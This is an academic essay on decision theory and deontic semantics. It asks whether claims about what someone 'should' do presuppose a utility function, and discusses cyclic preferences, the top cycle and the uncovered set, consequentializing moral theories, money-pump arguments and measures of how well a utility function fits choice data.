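In Cariani's other example, a football coach tells a less experienced colleague to concentrate the defence on the right if the opponents are likely to attack there. If we learn that such an attack is twice as likely as not, we can infer that the defence should concentrate on the right. A theory of "should" has to explain how probabilities support this inference.

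A puzzle from the philosopher Alf Ross favours expected value in particular. Suppose you should post a letter. It doesn't seem to follow that you should post it or burn it. In Kratzer's theory this does follow, because you post it or burn it in every world where you post it. On an expected-value theory it needn't follow. If posting the letter is worth 10, burning it −10 and leaving it on the table 0, and you are equally likely to carry out "post it or burn it" either way, its expected value is 0, no higher than that of leaving it on the table. Defenders of Kratzer can reply that "you should post it or burn it" is true but misleading, since it suggests that either act is acceptable.

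Lassiter (2011), in *Measurement and Modality*, concludes that we should stop treating words like "should" as claims about all the worlds in some set and treat them like gradable expressions instead.

The main objection to expected-value theories is that people can disagree about decision theory without misusing "should". Cariani argues that if a coherent theory of what people should do implies several "should" sentences, a theory of meaning shouldn't make those sentences contradict each other. In Allais's case, an adviser might say that you should take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble in the second. No assignment of values to sums of money gives the recommended option the higher expected value both times, so on an expected-value theory the adviser has contradicted himself. But people who accept independence usually think this is bad advice, and they can only think so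 because they understand it. The adviser could avoid the contradiction by counting regret as part of the outcome, but he shouldn't have to do that to use "should" correctly.

Carr proposes that the context supplies a decision rule as well as probabilities and values. "Should" can then mean "maximises expected value" in one conversation and follow a more cautious rule in another. This accounts for the envelopes, the 97% case and the adviser, and treats expected utility as one rule among several. Linguists and philosophers haven't settled on this approach. Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, agrees that a theory of "ought" should be neutral between decision theories but argues that neutrality leads to paradoxical problems of its own. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) returns to Kratzer's framework to try to explain how deontic modals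 depend on information.

Even if expected-value theories are right, they don't imply that Maurice has a utility function. The values come from the context and may have nothing to do with what the person wants. Cariani mentions a chess player who would like to lose and go home. If we are talking about good chess, we can truly tell this player, "You should move that pawn." At most, this presupposes a way of valuing chess positions.

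### Four options and a cycle

When we advise people on how to get what they want, their preferences do matter. Suppose that Maurice has a fourth option, a week in the office (d), and prefers home (a), Rome (b) and the mountains (c) to it:

a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a, and a ≻ d, b ≻ d, c ≻ d

If all four options are available, Maurice should not choose the office, because he would rather do any of the other three. This is true even though no utility function represents his preferences.

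A utility function that assigns 1 to home, Rome and the mountains and 0 to the office gives this verdict, since maximising utility then rules out only the office. A defender of the claim could cite this function, but it represents Maurice as indifferent among home, Rome and the mountains when he has a strict preference between every two of them. If only home and Rome are available, he has a reason to stay at home that the function does not represent. It also treats an even chance of home or the office as equally good as an even chance of Rome or the office, which none of his preferences supports.

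If the claim that "should" presupposes a utility function means only that some function matches each piece of advice, it is true but trivial. We construct the function by giving 1 to each option the person may choose and 0 to the others, so we need the advice first, as with menu tags. If the claim means that the function has to represent the person's preferences, Maurice is a counterexample.

It is harder to say why the office is a worse choice than the other three. The obvious rule is that you shouldn't choose an option if you prefer something else on the menu. That rules out the office, but it also rules out home, because Maurice prefers the mountains, and it rules out Rome and the mountains in the same way. He needs a rule that allows at least one of those three but not the office.

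Thomas Schwartz proposed one in *Rationality and the Myth of the Maximum* (1972). Maurice may choose any option from a set if he prefers nothing outside the set to anything in it, and no smaller set within it has the same property. When someone has a strict preference between every two options, there is exactly one such set, called the top cycle. Maurice's top cycle consists of home, Rome and the mountains. He doesn't prefer the office to any of them, and no smaller set of these three would qualify, because he would prefer an option left out to one that remained.

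The top cycle can include too many options. Suppose Maurice could also visit Rome but stay in a noisy hotel, and that he prefers both the original trip and home to this one, but prefers it to the mountains and the office. The noisy hotel belongs to the top cycle because a chain of preferences leads from it to the other destinations. He prefers it to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to the original trip. So the rule allows him to book the noisy hotel even though he could have the same holiday with a quiet one.

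A stricter rule uses the uncovered set, which contains the options that no other option covers. Option A covers option B if Maurice prefers A to B and to everything he prefers B to. The original trip covers the noisy one, since he prefers it to the noisy trip and also to the mountains and the office. All three original destinations cover the office. But home doesn't cover Rome, because he prefers Rome to the mountains and doesn't prefer home to the mountains. Nothing else covers Rome either, and similar reasoning applies to home and the mountains, so the uncovered set consists of the three original destinations.

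Brandl and Brandt mention the uncovered set as a way to handle cycles in group preferences when the group can't mix options. In their budget example, proposal D is in the same position as the noisy hotel. The top cycle includes D, but A covers it, and the maximal lottery gives D no weight.

Neither the top cycle nor the uncovered set determines which of the three destinations Maurice should choose. He may choose any of them, so it is neither true that he should go to Rome nor true that he shouldn't. A maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats, is more specific. It gives the office zero probability and each destination the same probability it would have if the office weren't an option. But to calculate those probabilities, Maurice needs to know how strong his preferences are, as well as which option he prefers in each pair. Whichever destination the lottery picks, he will still prefer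 another.

The three rules agree about the office, and none of them relies on a utility function. No utility function could reproduce the top cycle or the uncovered set on every menu. If only home and Rome are available, both rules require Maurice to stay at home, so home would need a higher utility than Rome. But both rules allow Rome when all four options are available, which would require Rome's utility to be at least as high as home's.

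Someone who thinks Maurice should give up his cyclic preferences can still agree about the office, because if he reversed any one of his preferences among the three destinations, he would have a consistent ranking with the office at the bottom.

### Duties and side constraints

Moral uses of "should" often don't seem to depend on a ranking. If Maurice has promised to feed a neighbour's cat, he should feed it because he promised. A moral code could consist entirely of duties and permit any act that violates none of them, without ranking the permissible acts.

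Some duties also seem to conflict with maximising anything. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) discusses Robert Nozick's view that rights are side constraints. On this view, you must not kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing two, although doing so would minimise the number of killings.

Many philosophers reply that we can rewrite such theories as instructions to bring about the best outcome, which they call consequentializing. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore proposed ranking outcomes by whatever the original theory counts as relevant to right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies this to Abe, who shouldn't break his promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises seem worse than one, so a neutral ranking would give the wrong answer. But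 we can give Abe his own ranking, in which breaking his promise is worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs.

Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that this is a better account of such constraints than Nozick's.

### What no ranking can reproduce

Brown worked out exactly which theories we can rewrite with a single ranking. He describes a moral theory by listing the options that it permits each person to choose from each finite menu of outcomes. These are always the highest-ranked options in one complete and transitive ranking if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

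- Agent neutrality: two people with the same menu may choose the same options.
- No moral dilemmas: every menu contains a permissible option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong on one menu, then y is wrong on every menu that includes x.

Side constraints conflict with agent neutrality. If only you violate a right in one outcome and only I violate one in another, we should each choose the outcome in which we don't violate a right ourselves. Brown considers a separate ranking for each person, but objects that there would then be no single good that everyone should maximise. This objection is a problem for consequentialism as he defines it, but not for the claim about "should", which requires only that each person has some utility function.

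The other two conditions cause more trouble. Some theories forbid every violation of a right, so a person who can't avoid violating one has only wrong options. Maximising utility can't forbid every option on a finite menu, because at least one always has the highest utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Martin Peterson suggested using a cyclic ranking: if A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then something outranks each option and all three are impermissible. This may save consequentialism, but no utility function can represent such a ranking. A cyclic ranking also can't produce a dilemma between two options, because each would have to outrank the other. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible, so he could reject any theory that contains them.

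It is harder to dismiss every theory that violates dominance. Brown's example is a utilitarian who is satisfied with outcomes that are good enough, meaning that they contain at least 80% as much well-being as the best available outcome. Consider two menus:

| Menu | Outcomes, by total well-being | Minimum required | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 |
| 2 | 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 |

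On the first menu, 100 is permissible and 80 isn't, so a utility function would need u(100) > u(80). On the second, both are permissible, so it would need u(100) = u(80). We could let the utilities depend on the menu, but that would reintroduce menu tags.

Self-other utilitarianism, which Theodore Sider proposed in 1993, also violates dominance. It permits an act that maximizes either total well-being or the total well-being of everyone except the agent. This allows agents to sacrifice more than others gain. Suppose an agent can produce one unit of well-being for both the agent and another person, for the other person only, or for the agent only. The agent may choose either of the first two options, but not the third. If we remove the first option, the agent may choose either of the other two. An agent can follow this theory without difficulty, but the theory uses two rankings, and no single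 utility function matches its verdicts.

### Rewriting a theory that we can rewrite

Even when the recipe works, it doesn't produce a VNM utility function. Brown considers only options with known outcomes, so his ranking doesn't determine how to compare lotteries. If the ranking includes absolute prohibitions, extending it to lotteries can violate continuity. James Dreier, for example, gives a broken promise a negative weight that takes priority over every other consideration. An agent might therefore refuse any extra chance of breaking a promise, however large the other benefits.

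Seth Lazar rewrites his moral theory in consequentialist form so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when people are uncertain about the facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone with this aim can accept that the rewritten theory gives the wrong explanation of why acts are right or wrong. A utility function can be a useful tool for applying a moral theory without being part of that theory.

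*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether we should rewrite a theory as more important than whether we can. Theories can also be rewritten in other directions, which is a problem for the claim that "should" presupposes a utility function. We can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises the balance of pleasure over pain. If a maximising version of Kant's ethics showed that Kantians presuppose a utility function, this Kantian version of utilitarianism would show that utilitarians presuppose respect for humanity.

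To show that duties depend on a ranking, a defender would have to argue that the ranking explains the duties. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought the reverse, that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. Some consequentialists answer that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, which gives him a reason to prefer keeping them, and that this preference explains his duty. They may be right, but their view is about what makes acts wrong. Carritt and Ross could reject it and still understand what "Abe should keep his promise" means.

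## Whether a person with cyclic preferences ought to revise them

Maurice can rule out the week in the office without changing any of his preferences, but perhaps he should change them anyway. The best-known reason is that he is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each fit his preferences but together leave him with the option he started with and less money.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money-pump argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In the version that opens Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university offers you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it brings more prestige for slightly less pay, and you prefer the full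 professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 to exchange one contract for another. After three exchanges you have your original contract back and are $60 poorer, and the dean can offer you the same exchanges again.

### The standard pump

Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. Suppose he has arranged to stay at home, and a travel agent offers to change his plans for $1 a time.

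| Trade | He gives up | He gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | The mountains | $1 |
| 2 | The mountains | Rome | $2 |
| 3 | Rome | Home | $3 |

He prefers what he gets to what he gives up every time, and ends up at home with $3 less. To conclude that his preferences are irrational, we need at least four premises:

- He will pay for a swap he prefers. Gustafsson thinks that anyone who prefers x to y must prefer it by some margin, and so would give up some small amount to get it.
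- He chooses myopically, treating each trade as if it were the last.
- His preferences stay the same throughout, whatever he has already swapped or paid.
- Staying at home with $3 less is worse for him than staying at home.

*a confusion about preference orderings* adds that a person must be able to trade the options. The money pump may therefore not work on Maurice if we split staying at home into two outcomes.

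The pump also has to exclude new information. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who pays to swap a circus ticket for an opera ticket, learns that the star is ill, and pays to swap back. This person has also paid to end up with the ticket they started with, but there is nothing wrong with their preferences.

### Seeing the trades in advance

The philosopher Frederic Schick attacked the second premise in 1986. He wrote that someone who sees what is coming can refuse to trade and "need not act as if he wore blinders". Foresight matters because, as Rabinowicz (2000) explains in *Money Pump with Foresight*, people who know more than we do can take advantage of us however rational we are. A loss therefore counts against Maurice's preferences only if he knows as much about the offers as the travel agent does.

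If he does know, he can use backward induction, which means working out what he would do at the last offer and reasoning back to the first.

1. At the third offer, he would have Rome and be $2 poorer. He prefers home at a total cost of $3, so he would accept.
2. At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to home at a cost of $3, while refusing would leave him with the mountains at a cost of $1. He prefers the mountains, so he would refuse.
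3. At the first offer, accepting would therefore lead to the mountains at a cost of $1, and refusing would leave him at home. He accepts.

Maurice trades once and goes to the mountains, which he prefers to staying at home even after paying the dollar. Rabinowicz shows that no pump of this kind, however many trades it involves, can leave such a person with something they like less than what they started with. They correctly predict where the first trade will lead, and make it only if they prefer that result.

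### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz had once accepted this defence, but in 1997 he found a way around it. Suppose the travel agent makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer that Maurice refuses. The result now depends only on how many times Maurice accepts:

| Offers accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Home for nothing |
| 1 | The mountains for $1 |
| 2 | Rome for $2 |
| 3 | Home for $3 |

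He prefers each row to the one above it, so he will accept the last offer however many he has already accepted. Since he knows this, he will also accept the second offer, because refusing it would leave him one row higher in the end. He accepts the first offer too, because he prefers home for $3, where accepting leads, to Rome for $2, where refusing leads. To stay at home for nothing, he would have to refuse all three offers, and he knows that he wouldn't refuse the last one.

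This reasoning requires Maurice to trust himself to choose rationally even after he has made a mistake. Suppose he thinks that if he accepted the first offer, he would foolishly refuse the other two and go to the mountains, but that if he refused the first, he would accept the other two and go to Rome. He should then refuse the first offer, since he prefers Rome. Accepting it would be a mistake, so the foolish refusals he predicts would come only after he had already made one. His prediction is therefore consistent with his being rational now, and he avoids the pump.

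Dougherty presses this objection in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014). He quotes Rabinowicz's denial that it applies, but Rabinowicz was discussing the standard pump. Rabinowicz does suggest that in a short series people could dismiss their past mistakes as isolated. Dougherty replies that one mistake would be enough to destroy some people's confidence.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem with a different series. Maurice again starts with home. He can refuse all three of these offers, but accepting one ends the series:

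1. Pay $1 and stay at home.
2. Swap home for Rome.
3. Swap home for the mountains.

Maurice pays $1 at the first offer, which looks absurd because he is paying for what he already has. If he reached the third offer, he would take the mountains. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between Rome and the mountains, and would take Rome. So at the first offer he is in effect choosing between home for $1 and Rome for nothing, and he prefers home by more than a dollar.

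This argument doesn't depend on what Maurice would do after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse both the first and second offers. He would then have made no mistake by the third offer, so he could expect to take the mountains. But then he should have accepted Rome at the second offer, which contradicts the supposition. So if refusing the first offer is rational, he will take Rome. But he prefers home for $1 to Rome, so refusing the first offer isn't rational.

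The series can be much longer. Working backwards, the last offer could be the mountains for 1 cent, preceded by Rome for 2 cents, home for 3 cents, and so on back to a first offer of home for $1,000,000.02. The same reasoning leads Maurice to accept the first offer. This assumes that his preferences among the three trips hold despite a one-cent difference at every price, including prices that would bankrupt him. That is hard to believe of a real traveller, but the short version involves only one dollar.

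*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) describes an earlier series of offers in which Maurice gives up a gift instead of paying. The agent offers him Rome for home, then the mountains for Rome, then home plus a dollar for the mountains, and stops as soon as he refuses. If he would still rather have the mountains than home plus a dollar, he would refuse the third offer. He would then refuse the second because he prefers Rome to the mountains, and the first because he prefers home to Rome. He stays at home without the dollar he could have had by accepting every offer.

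### Pumps without backward induction

Dougherty's own pump avoids backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. She can swap vanilla and some money for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. She prefers to make each swap whatever she does about the other two, so she makes all three and ends up with the same pints and less money. But this works only if her preferences between flavours don't depend on how much of each she has, and if no choice affects the others. Dougherty admits it can't be used against cycles among options that don't come in units.

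John Cantwell proposed a pump in which the person pays no matter what they do first. In Maurice's case, there are three travel agents, and he can visit only one. The first charges $1 for staying home and offers Rome for free. The second charges $1 for Rome and offers the mountains for free. The third charges $1 for the mountains and offers staying home for free. Whichever agent he visits, Maurice pays $1 for the option he prefers, although another agent was offering it for free.

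Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this is exploitation, citing Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016). If Maurice started with home and bought the mountains, he now has something he prefers, and the agents may have gained nothing. Someone might answer that it is foolish to pay for a trip another agency gives away, whether or not anyone profits. Gustafsson objects that, by the same reasoning, some infinite series of trades would make clearly rational preferences irrational.

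### Sticking to a plan

Maurice would be safe from every series of offers if he could choose a plan and stick to it. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Suppose Maurice would pick Rome given a free choice among the three options. When the agent offers to let him stay home for $1, he refuses and then accepts Rome, because that was his plan.

This requires Maurice to have a first choice among all three options, despite the cycle. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can still reasonably choose something from the whole set, and vicious otherwise. Under rules such as the uncovered set, Maurice's cycle is benign. If it were vicious, he would have no plan to stick to.

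Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because he assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the outcomes the person can still reach. Once Maurice is choosing between home for $1 and the offers that follow, his earlier plan is therefore irrelevant. *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this treats people as if they had no memory. Carlsmith also doubts that it is irrational to keep a commitment that conflicts with a later preference. Most people think it can be sensible to keep a resolution even when they no longer feel like it, so Gustafsson's assumption needs a defence.

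Rabinowicz thinks the ability to stick to a plan is useful but that rationality doesn't require it, since a decision can be rational given what the person now believes about their own self-control. He compares one person at different times to a couple who share their money. She prefers Rome to home and home to the mountains, while he prefers the mountains to Rome. If they plan to stay home, an agent can charge her to switch to Rome, then charge him to switch to the mountains, and then charge her to switch back to home. The couple pay three times and end up with their original plan, but neither of them has cyclic preferences or has chosen irrationally.

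### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Rabinowicz concludes that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited, but that this alone doesn't prove them irrational. We also have to ask whether they have good grounds for their preferences. He supports this with a case about belief.

A man fears that someone will brainwash him into being too sceptical about a claim, H. He thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that his probability for H will fall to ½, and that if it does, H will really have a probability of ¾. A bookmaker offers him three bets:

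- He pays $1 for a bet that returns $5 if his probability falls to ½.
- He pays $15 for a bet that returns $20 if H is true. The bookmaker refunds the $15 if his probability doesn't fall.
- If his probability does fall, he can sell the second bet back for $10.

Each bet is fair by his probabilities when he takes it. If his probability doesn't fall, he loses $1 on the first bet. If it does, he gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second, for a net loss of $1. Even if he foresees this, he still loses if the bookmaker will offer the third bet whatever he does and adds a few cents to each bet. But he would be foolish to trust a brainwashed opinion just to avoid this loss.

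Rabinowicz himself points out that the man has reason to distrust his later self, whereas Maurice expects to have the same preferences throughout, which weakens the comparison. The couple also differ from Maurice, because each of them has a consistent ranking and he doesn't. The cases show that people can be exploitable without being irrational, but whether this is true of Maurice depends on whether he has good reasons for all three preferences.

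In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), Isaac Levi rejected these arguments more completely, claiming that they fail to prove that rational people have acyclic preferences. Rabinowicz reports in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) that Levi accepted arguments about the consequences of choices made at one time but thought that arguments about a series of choices were invalid. Rabinowicz agrees that a loss from choices made at one time would be damning, but doubts that it would happen. If the travel agent offered all three swaps as a package, Maurice would see that he was being asked to pay $3 for nothing, and refuse.

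### Arguments and theorems

Some writers, especially on AI safety, have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a series of actions that is worse than another in some respect they care about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The VNM theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. The complete class theorem in statistics does connect maximising expected utility with avoiding policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't give Maurice a reason to make his transitive.

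Money-pump arguments do address Maurice, but their conclusions depend on premises that he can deny without contradicting himself. Gustafsson lists six for his argument against cycles:

- People use backward induction, at least where they have made no mistakes.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for nothing.
- Anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up something for it.
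- Only what a person can still reach matters to a choice.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If some possible situation would force a person's preferences to lead them into irrationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson's last premise is that being rational can't be a matter of luck, so it doesn't matter to him that Maurice will probably never meet such a travel agent. Someone asking whether it is worth Maurice's while to change his preferences could reasonably reject this premise and look at how often he is likely to lose money. Carlsmith suspects that such losses are rare, and that someone who wants more money or influence might gain more from practising public speaking than from revising cyclic preferences.

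Even if all six premises are true, they rule out only cycles, which isn't enough to give Maurice a VNM utility function. Gustafsson argues separately for the other axioms, but Thornley points out that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and that the argument for completeness is weaker.

Suppose Maurice's sister has no preference between Rome and an even chance of home or the mountains, and still has none if going to Rome also means losing $1. She might swap Rome for the lottery and then swap the lottery for Rome less $1. But her preferences don't require her to make the second swap, and she can avoid the loss by refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, but it would require Maurice to. If he has swapped home for the mountains, he must refuse Rome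 under this policy because he prefers home to Rome, even though he also prefers Rome to the mountains.

### Where to break the cycle

If Maurice does decide to change, the simplest way is to reverse one of his three preferences.

| Preference he reverses | What it came from | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Home over Rome | Boredom with sightseeing | Rome ≻ the mountains ≻ home |
| Rome over the mountains | Fear | The mountains ≻ home ≻ Rome |
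| The mountains over home | Not wanting to be a coward | Home ≻ Rome ≻ the mountains |

All three rankings protect him from the pump, so the threat of losing money gives him no reason to choose one over another. He doesn't even need to keep two of his old preferences, because any of the 13 ways to rank three options, counting ties, would protect him. Each ranking without ties also allows infinitely many VNM utility functions, because the middle option's utility can be anywhere between those of the best and the worst.

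Carlsmith argues that Maurice can't act coherently without overriding one of his preferences. If he avoids the pump by staying at home, he overrides his preference for the mountains over home. If he trades once and stops at the mountains, he overrides his preference for Rome over the mountains, and if he stops at Rome, he overrides his preference for home over Rome. People who say the pump teaches him rationality at no loss overlook that he sincerely holds all three preferences and may care about each more than he cares about a dollar.

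But some of this loss does not come from revision. If all three options are available, Maurice can choose only one, so he will turn down another that he now prefers to it, whether or not he revises his preferences. Revision adds to the loss when only two are available. If he adopts the first ranking in the table and next year has to choose between home and Rome, he will go to Rome, which he would now turn down.

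Katja Grace, another writer on AI, asks why an incoherent person should want to become coherent. Maurice paid $3 for a series of trades, each of which he saw as an improvement. If he can condemn the trades because they lost him money, he could equally approve of the loss because of the improvements. Grace also considers someone who thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. By switching between these valuations, they can justify almost any trade, including one that makes them less coherent. She adds that people do seem to become more coherent over time, and asks why.

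One answer is that Maurice can compare the result of the trades directly with where he started. He prefers staying at home to staying at home and being $3 poorer. The two outcomes differ only in money, so this is probably the preference he is surest of. It gives him a reason to distrust the chain of trades, though it doesn't show which trade is at fault.

Carlsmith thinks there are better arguments for transitivity than the money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an even chance of apples or pears, and another an even chance of oranges or grapes. The first seems better, since apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But the second also seems better, since grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. This is a problem even if nobody trades anything. A person with SSB preferences could avoid the contradiction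 by refusing to compare lotteries prize by prize, but would then violate independence. And if the person does want to restore consistency, neither the lotteries nor the money pump helps them decide which preference to drop.

### Preferences about preferences

Maurice might have meta-preferences, which are views about which of his preferences he would like to act on. If he is ashamed of his fear, he could reverse the preference it produced and rank the mountains first. If he thinks that worrying about cowardice is childish, he could rank home first.

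In a 2014 LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed that an AI serving people should use their stated meta-preferences whenever their choices were intransitive or violated independence. The AI would work out what a person would say if asked to resolve the conflict. If people didn't see why the conflict mattered, the AI would derive several consistent sets of preferences from their choices and let them pick one.

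Unlike the money pump, this can produce a specific answer, and the answer comes from Maurice. It may still fail, because his meta-preferences could form a cycle too. He might rather act on pride than fear, on fear than boredom, and on boredom than pride. If the AI then asked about two motives at a time and dropped the loser, the result would depend on which two it asked about first.

Another participant, who believed that people have hidden utility functions, asked what it could mean to resolve someone's intransitive preferences if they had no underlying transitive ones. The first participant replied that those who believe in a hidden utility function should explain what they mean by it, which is a fair demand but doesn't answer the question.

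One possible answer is that Maurice's reply is evidence about a ranking he already has. He could then be wrong about it, and we would want to check whether he gives the same reply on another day or when the question is worded differently. If his replies vary, we have little reason to believe the ranking exists. Carlsmith is suspicious of this assumption when people appeal to what someone would value "on reflection". He thinks they often assume the person has a hidden utility function because they don't know how to reason about someone without one.

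The other answer is that Maurice is adopting a ranking rather than reporting one, so his reply has no earlier ranking to match. He can still decide badly, for example if he misunderstands the options or the AI leaves out a ranking he would have liked better. But if he is well informed, under no pressure, and would be content with any of the three rankings, none of them is the correct one. The AI could use the ranking he adopts to book his next holiday, but it would be a mistake to say he had wanted that holiday all along.

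## When a utility function is faithful to an agent's behaviour

A ranking that Maurice adopts tomorrow can guide his later choices, but it doesn't describe the ones he has already made. When people say that someone has a utility function, they usually mean it as a description. A menu-tagged function matches any choices at all, so a match alone doesn't make the description a good one. A faithful utility function should pass five tests:

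1. We can say what the outcomes are before we see the choices.
2. The function agrees with the choices we have observed.
3. It correctly predicts choices from new menus.
4. It has few adjustable values compared with the number of choices it explains.
5. Something in the way the agent decides plays the role of the utilities.

### Passing some tests and failing others

Suppose a holidaymaker picks Spain over Greece and Greece over Turkey. If she also picks Spain over Turkey, a function that ranks Spain first, Greece second and Turkey third fits all three choices, and we would expect her to pick Spain from all three countries. If she picks Turkey over Spain instead, a menu-tagged function still fits, but we can't use it to predict which of the three she would pick.

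The prediction about Spain could be wrong. She might like to choose the middle-priced country whenever there is one, and so pick Greece from all three. But we learn more about her from a function that can fail in this way than from one that can't.

Maurice's utility function can count staying home as a coward as a fourth outcome, separate from simply staying home. This function passes the first test if he tells us in advance that he hates turning down a challenge, so that we can list all four outcomes before watching what he does, but not if we add the fourth only after he has picked the mountains over home. It passes the third test if he goes on to pick Rome from all three destinations, as it predicts. But boredom, fear and pride may each settle one choice without his ever weighing one against another. The function would then not correspond to how he decides, because nothing in his mind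 would play the role of the utilities.

A machine could fail only the fifth test. Suppose a booking program looks up its choice from each menu in a table, and the entries happen to fit the ranking home, Rome, mountains. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 match all of its choices and predict the ones we haven't seen. A second program stores those three numbers and picks the available option with the highest number. The two programs behave identically until someone edits them. Raising Rome's number to 1.2 in the second program makes it choose Rome over home, whether or not the mountains are also on the menu. Editing one entry in the first program's table changes its choice from only one menu. The fifth test therefore matters if we want to know how an agent will behave after something in it changes.

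### Three hundred choices

Suppose an agent chooses 100 times between each pair of the options a, b and c. It picks a over b 80 times, b over c 70 times and c over a 60 times, so its majority choices form a cycle.

The best ranking is a, b, c, which matches 80 + 70 + 40 = 190 of the 300 choices. The next best is c, a, b, with 170. Random choices would match any given ranking about 150 times. The cyclic relation matches 80 + 70 + 60 = 210 choices, the most possible for any rule that always gives the same answer for the same pair. A menu-tagged utility function also matches 210.

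With only three options, simplicity is barely a reason to prefer the ranking to the cycle. There are six strict rankings and eight ways to pick the winners of the three pairs, so allowing cycles adds only a little flexibility, and the cycle matches 20 more choices than the ranking does. With ten options, there would be about 3.6 million rankings and 35 trillion ways to pick the winners, so a ranking that matched the choices well would be much more impressive.

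It is also unclear which utility function fits best, because counting matches puts b above c, while fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry model makes them equal. When every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores in that model depend only on how often each option wins. Option a wins 120 of its 200 comparisons, while b and c win 90 each, so b and c get the same score. The model then predicts that the agent will choose a over b 60% of the time, b over c 50% and a over c 60%. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

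A mixture of rankings fits better, but not exactly, because the proportions sum to 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 and the triangle inequality limits the sum to 2. The mixture with the smallest squared error uses the ranking a, b, c about 43% of the time, c, a, b about 33% and b, c, a about 23%. It predicts proportions of 77%, 67% and 57%, each about three points too low. With 100 choices per pair, a mixture like this would produce a sum of 2.1 or more roughly one time in ten, so noise could explain the difference.

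These descriptions differ most on the menu that the agent hasn't faced:

| Description | Prediction for each pair (a over b, b over c, c over a) | Prediction for a, b and c together |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a, b, c | Always, always, never | Always a |
| Bradley–Terry scores | 60%, 50%, 40% | a 43%, b 29%, c 29% |
| Mixture of rankings | 77%, 67%, 57% | a 43%, b 23%, c 33% |
| Cyclic relation | Always, always, always | None |
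| Menu-tagged utilities | Always, always, always | None |

The Bradley–Terry figures for the larger menu assume that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two. The cyclic relation makes no prediction about three options without an extra rule, and the top cycle rule would permit all three. So only the ranking, the scores and the mixture make predictions about the larger menu that could be wrong.

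### Measuring the misfit

Economists have several ways to measure how far someone's choices are from maximising a utility function. In 1985 Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed finding the largest set of observations that is consistent with maximisation. If we require a strict ranking, that set contains 190 of the 300 choices here, or 63%. Even a rule that always picked the majority choice from each pair would miss 90 choices, so the cycle accounts for only 20 of the 110 we have to discard. The result also depends on whether we summarise the choices first. If we replace each pair's 100 choices with the majority choice, we have to discard one observation out of three.

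The swaps index, from a 2015 paper by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, also takes into account how bad each mistake is. For each ranking, it counts the available options ranked above the chosen one and adds up these counts over all the choices. It selects the ranking with the lowest total. A mistake on a menu of two always counts as one swap, so the index is 110 for our dataset and again selects a, b, c.

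The two measures can disagree when we include larger menus. Suppose the agent now chooses 100 times from all three options and picks option a 30 times, b 25 times and c 45 times.

| Ranking | Choices it fails to match | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 110 + 70 = 180 | 110 + 25 + 2 × 45 = 225 |
| c, a, b | 130 + 55 = 185 | 130 + 30 + 2 × 25 = 210 |

Houtman and Maks's measure still selects the ranking a, b, c. The swaps index selects c, a, b, because under a, b, c the agent picked the worst of three options 45 times. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest using the selected ranking to judge what is good for the person. Here, the choice of index would determine whether we gave the person a or c.

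In 2002, Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed counting the fewest rankings needed for each choice to be the best available option in at least one of them. Maurice needs two. The ranking home, Rome, mountains explains two of his choices from pairs, and Rome, mountains, home explains the third, as well as his choice of Rome from all three options. But n − 1 rankings are always enough for n options, so with three options anyone who doesn't fit one ranking needs exactly two. The count is even less informative for our 300 repeated choices, because the ranking a, b, c and its reverse together explain every possible choice from a pair.

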